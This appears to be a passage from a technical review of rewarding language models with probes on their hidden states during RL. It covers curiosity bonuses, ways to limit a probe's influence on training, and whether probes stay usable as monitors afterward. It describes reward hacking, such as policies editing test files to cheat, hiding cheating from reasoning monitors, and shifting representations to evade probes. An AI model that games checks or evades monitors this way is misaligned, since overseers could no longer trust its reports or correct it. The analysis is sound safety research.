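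The final win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 90.8% with the frozen copy, 87.1% with the live copy and 84.3% with plain GRPO. The paper concludes that freezing is essential, but the live copy kept nearly half of the frozen copy's gain over plain GRPO. The shaping network was also trained only on the frozen model's activations, so the experiment doesn't test a live copy with a shaping network that is refitted as the model changes.

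A bigger problem is that these win rates look far too high. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects the win rate for length. MeRLa's table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct 61.0% before any further training. Wizwand's *Instruction Following on AlpacaEval LC 2.0* lists 57.5% for GPT-4o and 39.3% for Llama-3.1-405B, a later model about fifty times as large. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists Google's Gemma 7B at 10.4% in a copy of the leaderboard from July 2024. The 8B Llama model trained with R2M reached only 38.2%.

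An unusual test set-up could explain the difference, and comparisons within MeRLa's table might then still hold. But other details also raise doubts. The paper says the shaping network has fewer than a million parameters, but its first layer alone would have about 3.1 million, given three input vectors of 4,096 numbers each and 256 hidden units. It also calls a drop of 3.7% the largest in its ablation, then reports one of 5.5%. The comparison of frozen and live copies is the right one to make, but its results deserve little weight until someone repeats it.

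### Curiosity and the choice of features

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for trying something new. They usually change the best policy while they last, and attempts to prevent this have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for turning any reward into a potential difference can change the best policy, as was discovered later. Bahrpeyma describes another approach, which adds the bonus when the agent earns it and subtracts it before the episode ends. If a language model gets a single reward per answer, the addition and subtraction cancel within that reward. Any bonus that has an effect in this setting must change the objective, at least for a while.

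Researchers first computed such bonuses from learned features in games where rewards are rare. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations that it predicted badly. Predicting every pixel of the next image would reward the agent for watching leaves move in the wind, which are hard to predict and irrelevant. Their method therefore predicts features of the image, $\phi(s)$, and pays

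$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction from the current features and the agent's action, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. To learn the features, a network tries to work out from two successive images which action the agent took. The movement of leaves doesn't help with that, so the features tend to leave it out.

The bonus should fall as the agent gets better at predicting familiar situations. But the features are being trained at the same time, which can change the bonus for reasons unrelated to how familiar a situation is. If every feature shrinks to half its size, the squared error falls to a quarter, although the agent has learned nothing. If the features change quickly, familiar situations can become hard to predict again.

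In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features in 54 environments, with curiosity as the only reward. They argued that good features should be compact, keep the relevant information and stay stable. Features from a network with fixed random weights did well, although they are stable but not trained to keep relevant information. Features learned by predicting actions did better than random ones in only 55% of the Atari games, though they carried over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

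Random network distillation, which Burda and other colleagues published later that year, takes advantage of this stability. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each observation into a vector, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce that vector on the observations the agent has met. The bonus is $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$, which is large for unfamiliar observations. Because $f$ is fixed, the bonus for a given observation changes only as $\hat f$ learns. $f(s)$ depends only on the current observation, so it stays predictable even when random events make future observations unpredictable. The method beat average human scores on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, without demonstrations.

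But fixed random features can't become more relevant as the agent learns. BYOL-Explore, which DeepMind published in 2022, gives up some stability to get better features. A network predicts the features that a slowly averaged copy of itself (the lagged copy described in the previous section) will compute from future observations. The prediction error both trains the network and serves as the novelty bonus. The copy's features improve with training, but slowly enough for the predictions to keep up.

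### Novelty in a language model's hidden states

A language model starts with features that are already informative, so it has less need for this extra machinery. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's hidden states directly. Their method, RepExp, averages the last-layer activations over the tokens of an answer and compresses the average with a random projection. For a group of $k$ answers with compressed vectors $h_1,\dots,h_k$, it computes

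$$b_i = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group's vectors cover, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda$ makes $\Sigma$ invertible. An answer gets a high bonus if its vector points in a direction that few others share. Suppose three answers have the vector (1, 0), a fourth has (0, 1), and $\lambda = 1$. Then $\Sigma$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, so the first three answers get 0.25 each and the fourth gets 0.5. RepExp multiplies the bonus by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds it to a verifier's reward of 0 or 1.

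The abstract describes the bonus as coming from the pre-trained model's hidden states. However, the hidden states in the reinforcement learning formulas use the current policy's weights $\theta$, so RepExp computes the bonus from the model being trained.

This bonus tolerates some kinds of drift that would ruin a probe. It has no fitted direction, so if all the activations rotate together, the distances and angles between answers stay the same and so do the bonuses, apart from the effect of the random projection, which RepExp redraws at every step. Rescaling the activations does change the bonuses, because $\lambda$ doesn't grow with them. If every vector in the example doubles in length, the bonuses become 0.31 and 0.80, and the gap between them roughly doubles, which gives the bonus more weight relative to the verifier's reward.

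RepExp also compares answers only with others in the same batch, using vectors computed with the same weights. A longer memory would be more useful in principle, because the bonus would stop rewarding ideas that the policy has already tried many times. But with a live copy of the model, stored vectors could become outdated as the weights change. Suppose the memory holds nine earlier copies of an answer, each with the vector (1, 0). With $\lambda = 1$, the same answer gets a bonus of $1/(1+9) = 0.1$ when it appears again if the representations haven't changed. If they have turned by 90°, its vector is (0, 1), and it gets a bonus of 1 as if it were completely new. A frozen copy would avoid this error, but it would not learn to distinguish kinds of solution that the starting model represents alike.

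Informative features make a clear difference in a simpler test without training. RepExp picks a varied subset from thousands of answers, and its efficiency is measured by how many of them a verifier must check before finding a correct one. With Qwen-2.5-14B, RepExp improved efficiency by more than 50% on four of the five mathematics and coding tasks. With the weakest model, which has half a billion parameters, it gave no benefit or did harm. Averaging the features over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using those of the last token.

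The features can come from a different model than the one that writes the answers. In a test on proteins, one model proposed sequences and another supplied the representations. RepExp needed an average of 6.7 attempts to find a sequence that a structure predictor rated as plausible, compared with 240.3 for random selection.

### What the bonus does during training

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with and without the bonus. They measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Plain GRPO raised pass@$k$ for small $k$ but lowered it below the starting model's level for large $k$, because the policy kept giving similar answers. RepExp largely prevented this drop, but did slightly worse than plain GRPO for small $k$. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 answers from the RepExp policy were as likely to include a correct one as 256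 from the GRPO policy.

They also compared RepExp with a method that uses output probabilities instead of hidden states, giving more reward to answers the current policy is unlikely to produce. RepExp matched that method's results at 256 answers with only a quarter to half as many, although on AIME the other method was slightly ahead up to about 64 answers. Hidden states therefore seem better than output probabilities for finding usefully varied answers when many are sampled.

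The policy might have raised its bonus through its representations, spreading out its activations for answers that are really alike. If this raised every bonus in a group equally, GRPO would cancel the increase, so there is less pressure towards it than with a probe. There is also some evidence that the text changed. When Tuyls and colleagues scored answers with the starting model, it gave lower probability to the RepExp policy's answers than to the GRPO policy's.

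The text route is easier to see, because nonsense is also novel. RepExp no longer helped when Tuyls and colleagues selected from answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct.

During training, the verifier limits this problem. The bonus lies between 0 and 1, so with $\beta$ below 1 a correct answer always scores higher than an incorrect one. But when all the answers in a group are wrong, the verifier gives each of them 0, and only the bonus distinguishes them. In the example with bonuses of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the GRPO formula gives advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, however small $\beta$ is. The method is meant to do this on hard problems, where trying something different may be the only way to find a solution. But the push towards the unusual answer is just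 as strong if that answer is gibberish.

RepExp also computes its bonus afresh for each batch, so an unusual answer still receives a bonus at the end of training. In random network distillation, by contrast, the bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. RepExp's persistent bonus keeps the policy from settling on one way of solving a problem, but it also means the policy never trains on the verifier's reward alone.

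*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers the same bonus as an optional extra for tasks without checkable answers. It averages the last layer's activations over the answer, as Tuyls and colleagues do, but compresses them to 256 numbers. It describes the activations only as the model's representations and says it follows the RepExp method, which suggests that they come from the live copy of the model. The risk is greater on these tasks because there is no reliable verifier to give a novel but bad answer a zero. Tuyls and colleagues list exploring without verifiable rewards while limiting reward hacking as an open problem.

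## Limiting how much the internal score can steer training

A score read from hidden states usually does change which answers earn the most, so a trainer who wants to use one has to limit its influence in some other way. Let $v$ be a verifier's score for an answer and $s$ the internal score, between 0 and 1. The main designs are:

| Design | Formula | What it blocks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
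| Gating | Reward $v \cdot s$ | High rewards for answers the verifier rejects | A verifier for every answer |
| Selection | Reward $v$, using only the answers with the highest $s$ | Rewards for selected answers that are wrong | A verifier for the selected answers |
| Baseline | Advantage $v_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j$ | Any effect of $s$ on the expected update | A verifier and $G \ge 2$ answers per prompt |
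| KL penalty | Objective minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Large changes in output probabilities | A reference model |
| Activation penalty | Loss plus $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2$ | Drift on chosen reference texts | Saved activations for those texts |
| Frozen lower layers | No updates up to the probe's layer | The representation route | Enough trainable layers above the probe |

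### Multiplying by a verifier

If the reward is the sum $v + s$, an answer can receive $s$ without being correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run with an additive reward in which the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. Its remedy is to give the extra rewards only when the answer is correct.

Yeung and Ramaswamy limited the probe's influence on Countdown, where using its score as the whole reward had led to collapse. They multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, which is 0.1 for a readable but wrong equation, so the reward for a wrong answer could not exceed 0.1. Training for 100 steps from the imitation checkpoint did not collapse. On 500 puzzles with 16 responses each, the first answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the program's score alone.

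That 2.8-point gain is statistically significant only if all 8,000 responses are treated as independent, but responses to the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. Using one response per puzzle, Yeung and Ramaswamy get a p-value of about 0.18, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.37. The absence of collapse is the more useful result, though it comes from a single run.

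The cap leaves two gaps. First, a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.05, less than the 0.1 earned by a wrong answer with a perfect probe score. Second, if every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by probe score. GRPO would divide those small differences by their standard deviation, making the update the same as if the probe were the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so such updates stayed small. Giving wrong answers a verifier score of 0 closes both gaps.

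Even then, the policy can increase its reward by becoming less accurate. The average reward is the share of correct answers times the average internal score of those answers. A policy that is right 60% of the time with an average score of 0.5 gets 0.30, while one that is right 40% of the time with an average score of 0.9 gets 0.36. With a reward of $v(0.9 + 0.1s)$, the more accurate policy gets the higher average, 0.57 compared with 0.40.

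A gate also lets through any answer the verifier wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that these answers can make up a growing share of accepted answers while overall correctness improves. For example, if acceptance rises from 40% to 80% and the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 5% to 15%, correct accepted answers still rise from 38% to 68% of all answers.

Multiplying the verifier's score by the internal score can sometimes correct for the verifier's mistakes, because a low score from either makes the product low. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a verifier's score by that of a discriminator, a separate model that learns to tell example solutions from the policy's own. In one task, a version of Countdown, the policy can cheat by editing the test file. Training on the flawed verifier alone led to cheating in more than 96%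 of answers, while training on the product kept cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Adding the two scores worked less well because the verifier still rewarded cheating answers. On a bug-fixing task, the sum and the product did about equally well. The discriminator was trained throughout and did not use the policy's activations, so these results support multiplying scores more than they support using probes.

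*VeriGate* (2026) gates a learned model's scores for individual reasoning steps. Without the gate, the learned score rose quickly while the verifier's hardly moved, and adding the gate made the two rise more closely together. But the comparison used hard problems on which the verifier's score stayed near zero under every method, so it provides little evidence about whether gating improves accuracy.

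### Letting the probe choose the training samples

In another Countdown run, Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled eight responses per puzzle and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores. The checking program still supplied the reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, a gain of 1.5 points, which again isn't significant when puzzles are the unit of analysis.

They describe this as selection only, because the probe's score never enters the advantage. But selection does affect what training optimizes. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the probe keeps answer $i$ and 0 if it drops it. With a baseline $b$, the update is

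$$\sum_i k_i\,(v_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the update for a reward of $k_i(v_i - b)$, where $k_i$ comes from the probe. With $b = 0.5$, a correct answer earns +0.5 if the probe keeps it and 0 if the probe drops it. Among correct answers, training therefore favours the kind the probe keeps.

For wrong answers, by contrast, a high probe score tends to lower the reward. A wrong answer that the probe overrates is likely to be among the four selected and receive −0.5, while one with a low probe score receives 0. Selection therefore discourages the exploit that ruined the earlier Countdown runs, as long as the verifier catches the wrong answers.

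The policy's average number of answers per response did fall, from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as learning to commit early and get it right. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. Their appendix also reports that, in some related runs, the software cut off every training response after its first answer. If it did so here too, the probe's score could not have favoured responses with one answer over responses with several, and the reason for the change is unclear.

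Without a verifier, selection offers much less protection. Training the policy to imitate the kept answers is the same as giving them a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the probe again determines the whole reward. Keeping the top half can at most double an answer's probability per round, but a flawed kind of answer that starts at 1% and is always kept can still reach 64% in six rounds.

### Using the probe only as a baseline

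A baseline limits the probe's influence most strictly. The verifier supplies the reward, and the probe only estimates what score to expect. For answer $i$, the baseline $b_i$ is the average probe score of the *other* answers to the same prompt. Because the policy samples its answers independently, $b_i$ is independent of $y_i$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)] = 0$$

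The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

Subtracting $b_i$ therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, no matter what the probe measures or how far its readings have drifted. A bad probe can still make the updates noisy. If the policy solves a puzzle 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 gives advantages of 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. If the probe has drifted to 5, the advantages are −4 and −5, so each update strongly pushes down the probability of the sampled answer, right or wrong, and the updates are correct only on average over many samples.

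Leaving out the answer's own score is essential. If the software subtracted $s_i$ from $v_i$, the reward would become $v - s$, and the policy would learn to write answers that the probe underrates.

Yeung and Ramaswamy implemented a leave-one-out baseline but did not test it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, POISE, in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. The policy writes two answers per prompt, and a linear probe predicts the prompt's average verifier reward from the policy's current hidden states and token entropies. Each answer's baseline comes from the other answer's activations. POISE refits the probe on recent answers at every step, and the probe's accuracy stayed steady throughout training.

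POISE needs only two answers per prompt, so the same computing budget covers more prompts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with POISE averaged 58.1 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for a strong variant of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and 56.4 for RLOO with two. In a separate mathematics test, the starting model scored 25.8. Training with POISE raised the score to 50.1, but only to 40.7 when each answer's baseline came from its own activations.

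As with exact shaping, the probe can make learning cheaper but adds no incentive beyond the verifier's reward.

### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty needs no verifier. For a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

No answer can therefore become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 22,000, so an exploit that the reference model produces one time in a million can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used on Countdown, the limit is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to have any practical effect.

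Damani and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on their version of Countdown, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three. They attribute this to the penalty's focus on single tokens, since a cheating answer can share most of its wording with an honest one. Even without that problem, the formula gives little reason to expect protection at such low coefficients.

By contrast, a strong penalty can discourage useful changes to the policy. In tests by *ARMOR* (2026), a coefficient of 1.0 penalized all changes alike. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalizing the size of the policy gradient instead, to steer the policy towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

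The KL penalty directly limits how much training can raise the score by changing the model's text, because that requires different output probabilities, but it only indirectly limits raising the score by changing the representations. Suppose training rotates the last layer's activations $h$ by $R$ and changes the output matrix from $W_o$ to $W_o R^{-1}$. The output probabilities stay the same, because $W_o R^{-1} R h = W_o h$, so the KL penalty is zero. But a fixed probe's score changes from $w \cdot h$ to $w \cdot Rh$. If a 90° rotation turns $h = (2, 1)$ into $(-1, 2)$, the score from a probe that reads the second number rises from 1 to 2.

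Training is unlikely to produce such a perfectly compensated rotation. If a model's outputs barely change, its representations probably haven't changed much either, so a KL penalty may well slow drift in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on that drift.

### Penalizing changes in the activations

A trainer can limit drift more directly by choosing some reference texts, saving the starting model's activations $h_0$ for them, and penalizing any change. A narrower version penalizes only movement along the probe's direction:

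$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot h_\theta - w \cdot h_0)^2\big]$$

There seem to be no published tests of either version with an internal reward. The closest experiments use supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes movement along a direction that affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. Penalty weights of 0.1 or 0.2 typically reduced drift and kept the model safer without hurting task performance. Weights of 1 or 2 made it safer still, but it learned less. The direction moved most at the start of training, so the improved method applies a strong penalty early and then drops it.

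In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied models that learn to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, and then start to misbehave on others. They found 20 sparse-autoencoder features that control this behaviour and penalized the model for moving them in the harmful direction relative to a frozen copy. Across six subjects, this cut the wider misbehaviour by 93% and reduced performance on the training task by about 4%. The method gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty.

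With longer training, the misbehaviour came back even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests suggest that the model had started using other directions at or before the same layer. A penalty on a probe's direction could fail in the same way, keeping the probe's reading steady while the model shifts to representing the property along other directions.

A penalty can also allow harmless movement. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies no penalty while a model stays within a normal range along one direction, and a squared penalty outside that range. In a model that had picked up malicious responses from another model's data, this reduced the rate of those responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. The paper measures movement from output probabilities rather than internal representations, so its method is closer to a KL penalty aimed at a single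 trait.

The choice of reference texts matters because the policy can drift on any text outside the set. Using the policy's latest answers would fix that, but the frozen copy would then have to process each one, so it would be simpler to compute the reward from the frozen copy.

### Freezing the layers below the probe

Soubki and colleagues kept the features they tracked from drifting by training only the layers above them, but their reward didn't depend on those features. If the reward came from a probe on the frozen layers, training couldn't raise the score by changing how the model represents a given text, and this wouldn't require a second model in memory. Training could still raise the score by changing the text the model writes. No published experiment seems to combine frozen lower layers with a probe reward.

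There is little evidence on how much a policy loses when only its upper layers can learn. In *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), financial forecasting models trained with GRPO did best with at least half of their encoder layers frozen, though the differences were small. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO changed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model most around layer 12, in the middle of the network. Freezing every layer up to a probe in the middle could therefore block much of the change that training normally makes. Other studies found the largest changes near the output, in which case freezing the lower layers would matter less.

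The lower layers can still learn if a trainer updates them with a separate objective. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this in small control tasks. A teacher that sees the whole situation and a student that sees only part of it share a representation, which training limits to what both can observe. The reward updates only the policy on top. When the reward also updated the representation, the teacher still succeeded almost every time in two navigation tasks, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28% in one and 18% in the other. Reward updates can thus make a representation less useful to other components that rely on it, even when the reward doesn't encourage this. A probe would still need refitting whenever the separate objective changed the layers it reads.

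### When there is no verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that gating, selection and baselines matter even more on tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, because an internal score may be the only training signal. But all three designs, as they describe them, rely on a verifier to limit the internal score's influence. Choi and colleagues leave open whether their baseline would work with noisier rewards, such as grades from another model.

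Without a verifier, a trainer can still limit how far the policy moves or prevent it from raising the score by changing its representations, but neither shows whether a change is an improvement. Checks weaker than a verifier can help a little. For instance, RLFR's legibility and relevance factors filter out gibberish and evasions, but a fluent false statement passes both.

Occasional human checks may be a better substitute. Suppose a probe gives a certain kind of wrong answer 0.9 and a sound one 0.7. If a person checks 10% of answers at random and each failed check subtracts 5 points, the wrong answer averages $0.9 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$, which is below the sound answer's 0.7. Any penalty above 2 would be enough to make the sound answer score higher on average. However, rare, large penalties make the updates noisier, and the person still has to recognize a wrong answer, which may be the hardest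 part on open-ended tasks.

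## Whether a probe used in training can still be trusted as a monitor

A probe can also monitor a trained model for things its text may not reveal, such as lying. The most common objection to internal rewards is that training on a probe ruins it as a monitor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, summed up the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

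Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. Developers rely on the analysis to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on it destroys that ability where they need it most. Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment in which models penalised for writing about cheating in their reasoning learned to cheat without writing about it.

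The rule also covers indirect pressure. If a monitor flags cheating and the developer repairs the training task in response, the monitor has influenced the model. By that standard, a probe reward is unacceptable even with ordinary policy gradient, which omits the reading term.

Part of the objection is that the probe used in training stops working. Wong and colleagues' coding runs support this, since their probe caught far fewer stored hacks after training than before, but a developer can replace one broken probe fairly easily. The objection also includes a much broader claim, that no probe works after training. If that were true, developers could not use probes to monitor the trained model at all.

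### What training did to toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested both claims on a small scale. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters and no safety training, to reply to toxic online comments. They labelled the replies with a text classifier and trained each probe on 500 of them.

In the preference runs, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. In a comparison run, the text classifier chose the pairs instead.

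In the imitation runs, the model learned to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments, as it might when a developer trains on unfiltered text from social media. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic, and $\lambda$ is 1.

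Wehner and Fritz then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, two held-out probes fitted to other replies, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. The starting model's replies were toxic 22% or 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
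| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to detect after preference training with a probe than with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish preferred from rejected replies leads the model to keep the features that the probe uses. I find this hard to reconcile with their method, because the model received only pairs of texts in both cases.

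 The probes also scored every reply before training began, using the starting model, so this design has the same protection as a frozen copy.

A simpler explanation is that the classifier run removed the most obvious toxicity and left borderline replies, which are harder for any probe to classify. Chance could also explain much of the gap. Each method ran only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test replies. If the AUROC of 0.770 also comes from 100 replies, its standard error is about 0.09.

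The imitation runs are a harsher test because training differentiated through the probe while the text stayed fixed, so the penalty could fall only if the same comments produced different activations. Compared with plain imitation, AUROC was 0.032 lower for the single training probe and 0.010 lower for the held-out probes, while refitted probes did slightly better. These results weakly support the modest claim and do not support the larger one.

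However, the penalty also did little to reduce toxicity, lowering the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. In further runs with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised $\lambda$ as high as 1,000, and 34% to 39% of replies were still toxic. Training may therefore have lowered the heavier penalty by changing the model's activations without making its replies much less toxic. The paper doesn't report probe accuracy for these runs, where it would have been most informative.

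Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores together and kept their order. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would miss more toxic replies until someone reset the threshold. The same text classifier labelled the probes' data and counted the toxic replies, so these figures don't measure any kind of toxicity that the classifier overlooks.

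### How independent is a held-out probe?

Using ten probes raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 in the preference runs but made no clear difference in the imitation runs. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a developer can refit probes afterwards. They estimate that ten probes need ten times the resources of one, which seems too high because all ten can use activations from the same forward pass, and the extra resource they mainly need is labelled data.

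The directions of their ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, although all the probes detected the same property at the same layer. This allows a rough estimate of how evading some probes affects another. Suppose training makes the smallest change to a toxic text's activations that lowers the average score of $k$ training probes by 1. If all the probe vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$, a held-out probe's score falls by

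$$\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}$$

With $c = 0.25$, evading ten training probes takes a change in activations about 1.75 times as large as evading one, so an ensemble is harder to evade. But if training does evade it, the score of a held-out probe of the same kind falls about three times as much, by 0.77 instead of 0.25.

A held-out probe should therefore differ from the training probes in more than the texts it was fitted on. It could read another layer, use labels from a different source, or be a different kind of classifier.

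### Refitting after training and refitting during it

A probe refitted once, after training has finished, puts no pressure on the model, and the evidence that refitting works is fairly encouraging. Besides the toxicity results, Duan found that refitting recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to ordinary updates, and harmfulness stayed linearly readable in models whose activations had shifted so that a fixed harmfulness probe no longer detected it. Refitting can still fail, as it did with Dingeto's models, because their training had removed the content itself.

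Refitting also needs labelled examples of the behaviour. A text classifier can supply them for toxicity, but not for lies that no one can recognize from the text. Old examples may not help if the trained model lies in a new way.

If a developer refits the probe during training, each new probe becomes part of the reward. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), expects refitting to make the reward more effective but worries that it trains models to have representations that are hard to probe at all. He thinks a developer who keeps the probe frozen can probably fit another one after training.

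A toy model shows how the damage could build up. Let a single direction separate good from bad texts, and let each fitted probe have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. (Two such probes with independent errors would have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, as Wehner and Fritz's did.) Removing all the separation along one probe's direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 87%, of the total. If the trainer then fits an equally imperfect probe to what remains, and training defeats that one as well, the separation after $n$ rounds is

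$$d_n = 0.87^n\,d_0$$

With an initial separation of 2 standard deviations, the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.92. This falls to 0.89 after one round, 0.75 after five and 0.63 after ten. Training against one frozen probe does little harm here, but training against a repeatedly refitted probe removes most of the information any linear probe could use.

A commenter on Nanda's essay objects that each refit carries the same risk as the original decision to train on a probe, so a model that has so far only moved the property to another linear direction will probably do so again. Nanda replies that repeated refitting applies much more pressure in total. The toy model is consistent with both views, since each round causes the same 13% loss and the losses accumulate. But it leaves out any pressure to keep the property readable. A model that needs to represent whether its code works may rebuild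 the separation between rounds.

The case for refitting is that a stale probe no longer measures the property it rewards. For example, the models satisfied the fixed harmfulness probe while still writing largely harmful text. A trainer who keeps using such a probe gets neither better behaviour nor a working monitor.

Reading from a frozen copy avoids much of this dilemma, because a change in the policy's own representations does not by itself raise the reward, however often the trainer refits the probe. Nanda's worry applies mainly to live and lagged copies. POISE refits a probe on live activations at every step, and the probe's accuracy stays steady, but POISE uses the probe only as a baseline, so training does not reward the policy for defeating it.

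A commenter on a related essay by Steven Byrnes proposes differentiating through the fitting of the probe as well. If the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of honest and dishonest texts, rotating the activations also rotates the probe, so it doesn't lower the penalty. Training could still lower the penalty by making the two sets of activations more alike, which is the outcome Nanda fears. To prevent that, the loss function would also have to reward keeping them apart.

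### Keeping some measures out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts training on some measures of good behaviour if the developer holds others back for evaluation and trains on nothing remotely similar to them. Under this condition, a developer may train on model internals as well as outputs, as long as the held-out measures would still detect a failure.

An example by Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes, shows why a measure is worth more outside training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to pass it. If the developer trains on the test, every model passes, and a pass leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. If the developer only discards models that fail, the chance for a model that passes is

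$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes, which would be expensive for a large model.

By the same arithmetic, a second held-out test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. If it made exactly the same errors as the first, the chance would stay at 50%.

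Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's essay, doubts that developers who train on activations will have an independent test left. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations, but there is no deeper level to examine after that. Nanda answers that activations support many tools, so a nonlinear probe may still work when a linear one fails, and a probe for one concept may still work after training on another. Schoen also expects developers to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily provide that proof.

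The evidence on held-out monitors is mixed. When Wehner and Fritz penalized the imitating model with a single probe, the held-out probes lost only about a third as much accuracy as the training probe. With ten probes, the held-out probes lost almost as much as the training probes did. In Wong and colleagues' runs, language-model judges that played no part in training lost roughly three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge that did, so being held out didn't make them independent. RLFR's probes still worked on the trained policy, but they had supplied the reward, and selection could have improved their results only slightly in that test, so the result provides little evidence about held-out monitors.

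A developer can measure this correlation in a trial run by training on one measure until it fails and checking which others fail with it. The trial needs a task with a reliable verifier, and the result may not carry over to tasks without one.

### Keeping the reward from updating what the probe reads

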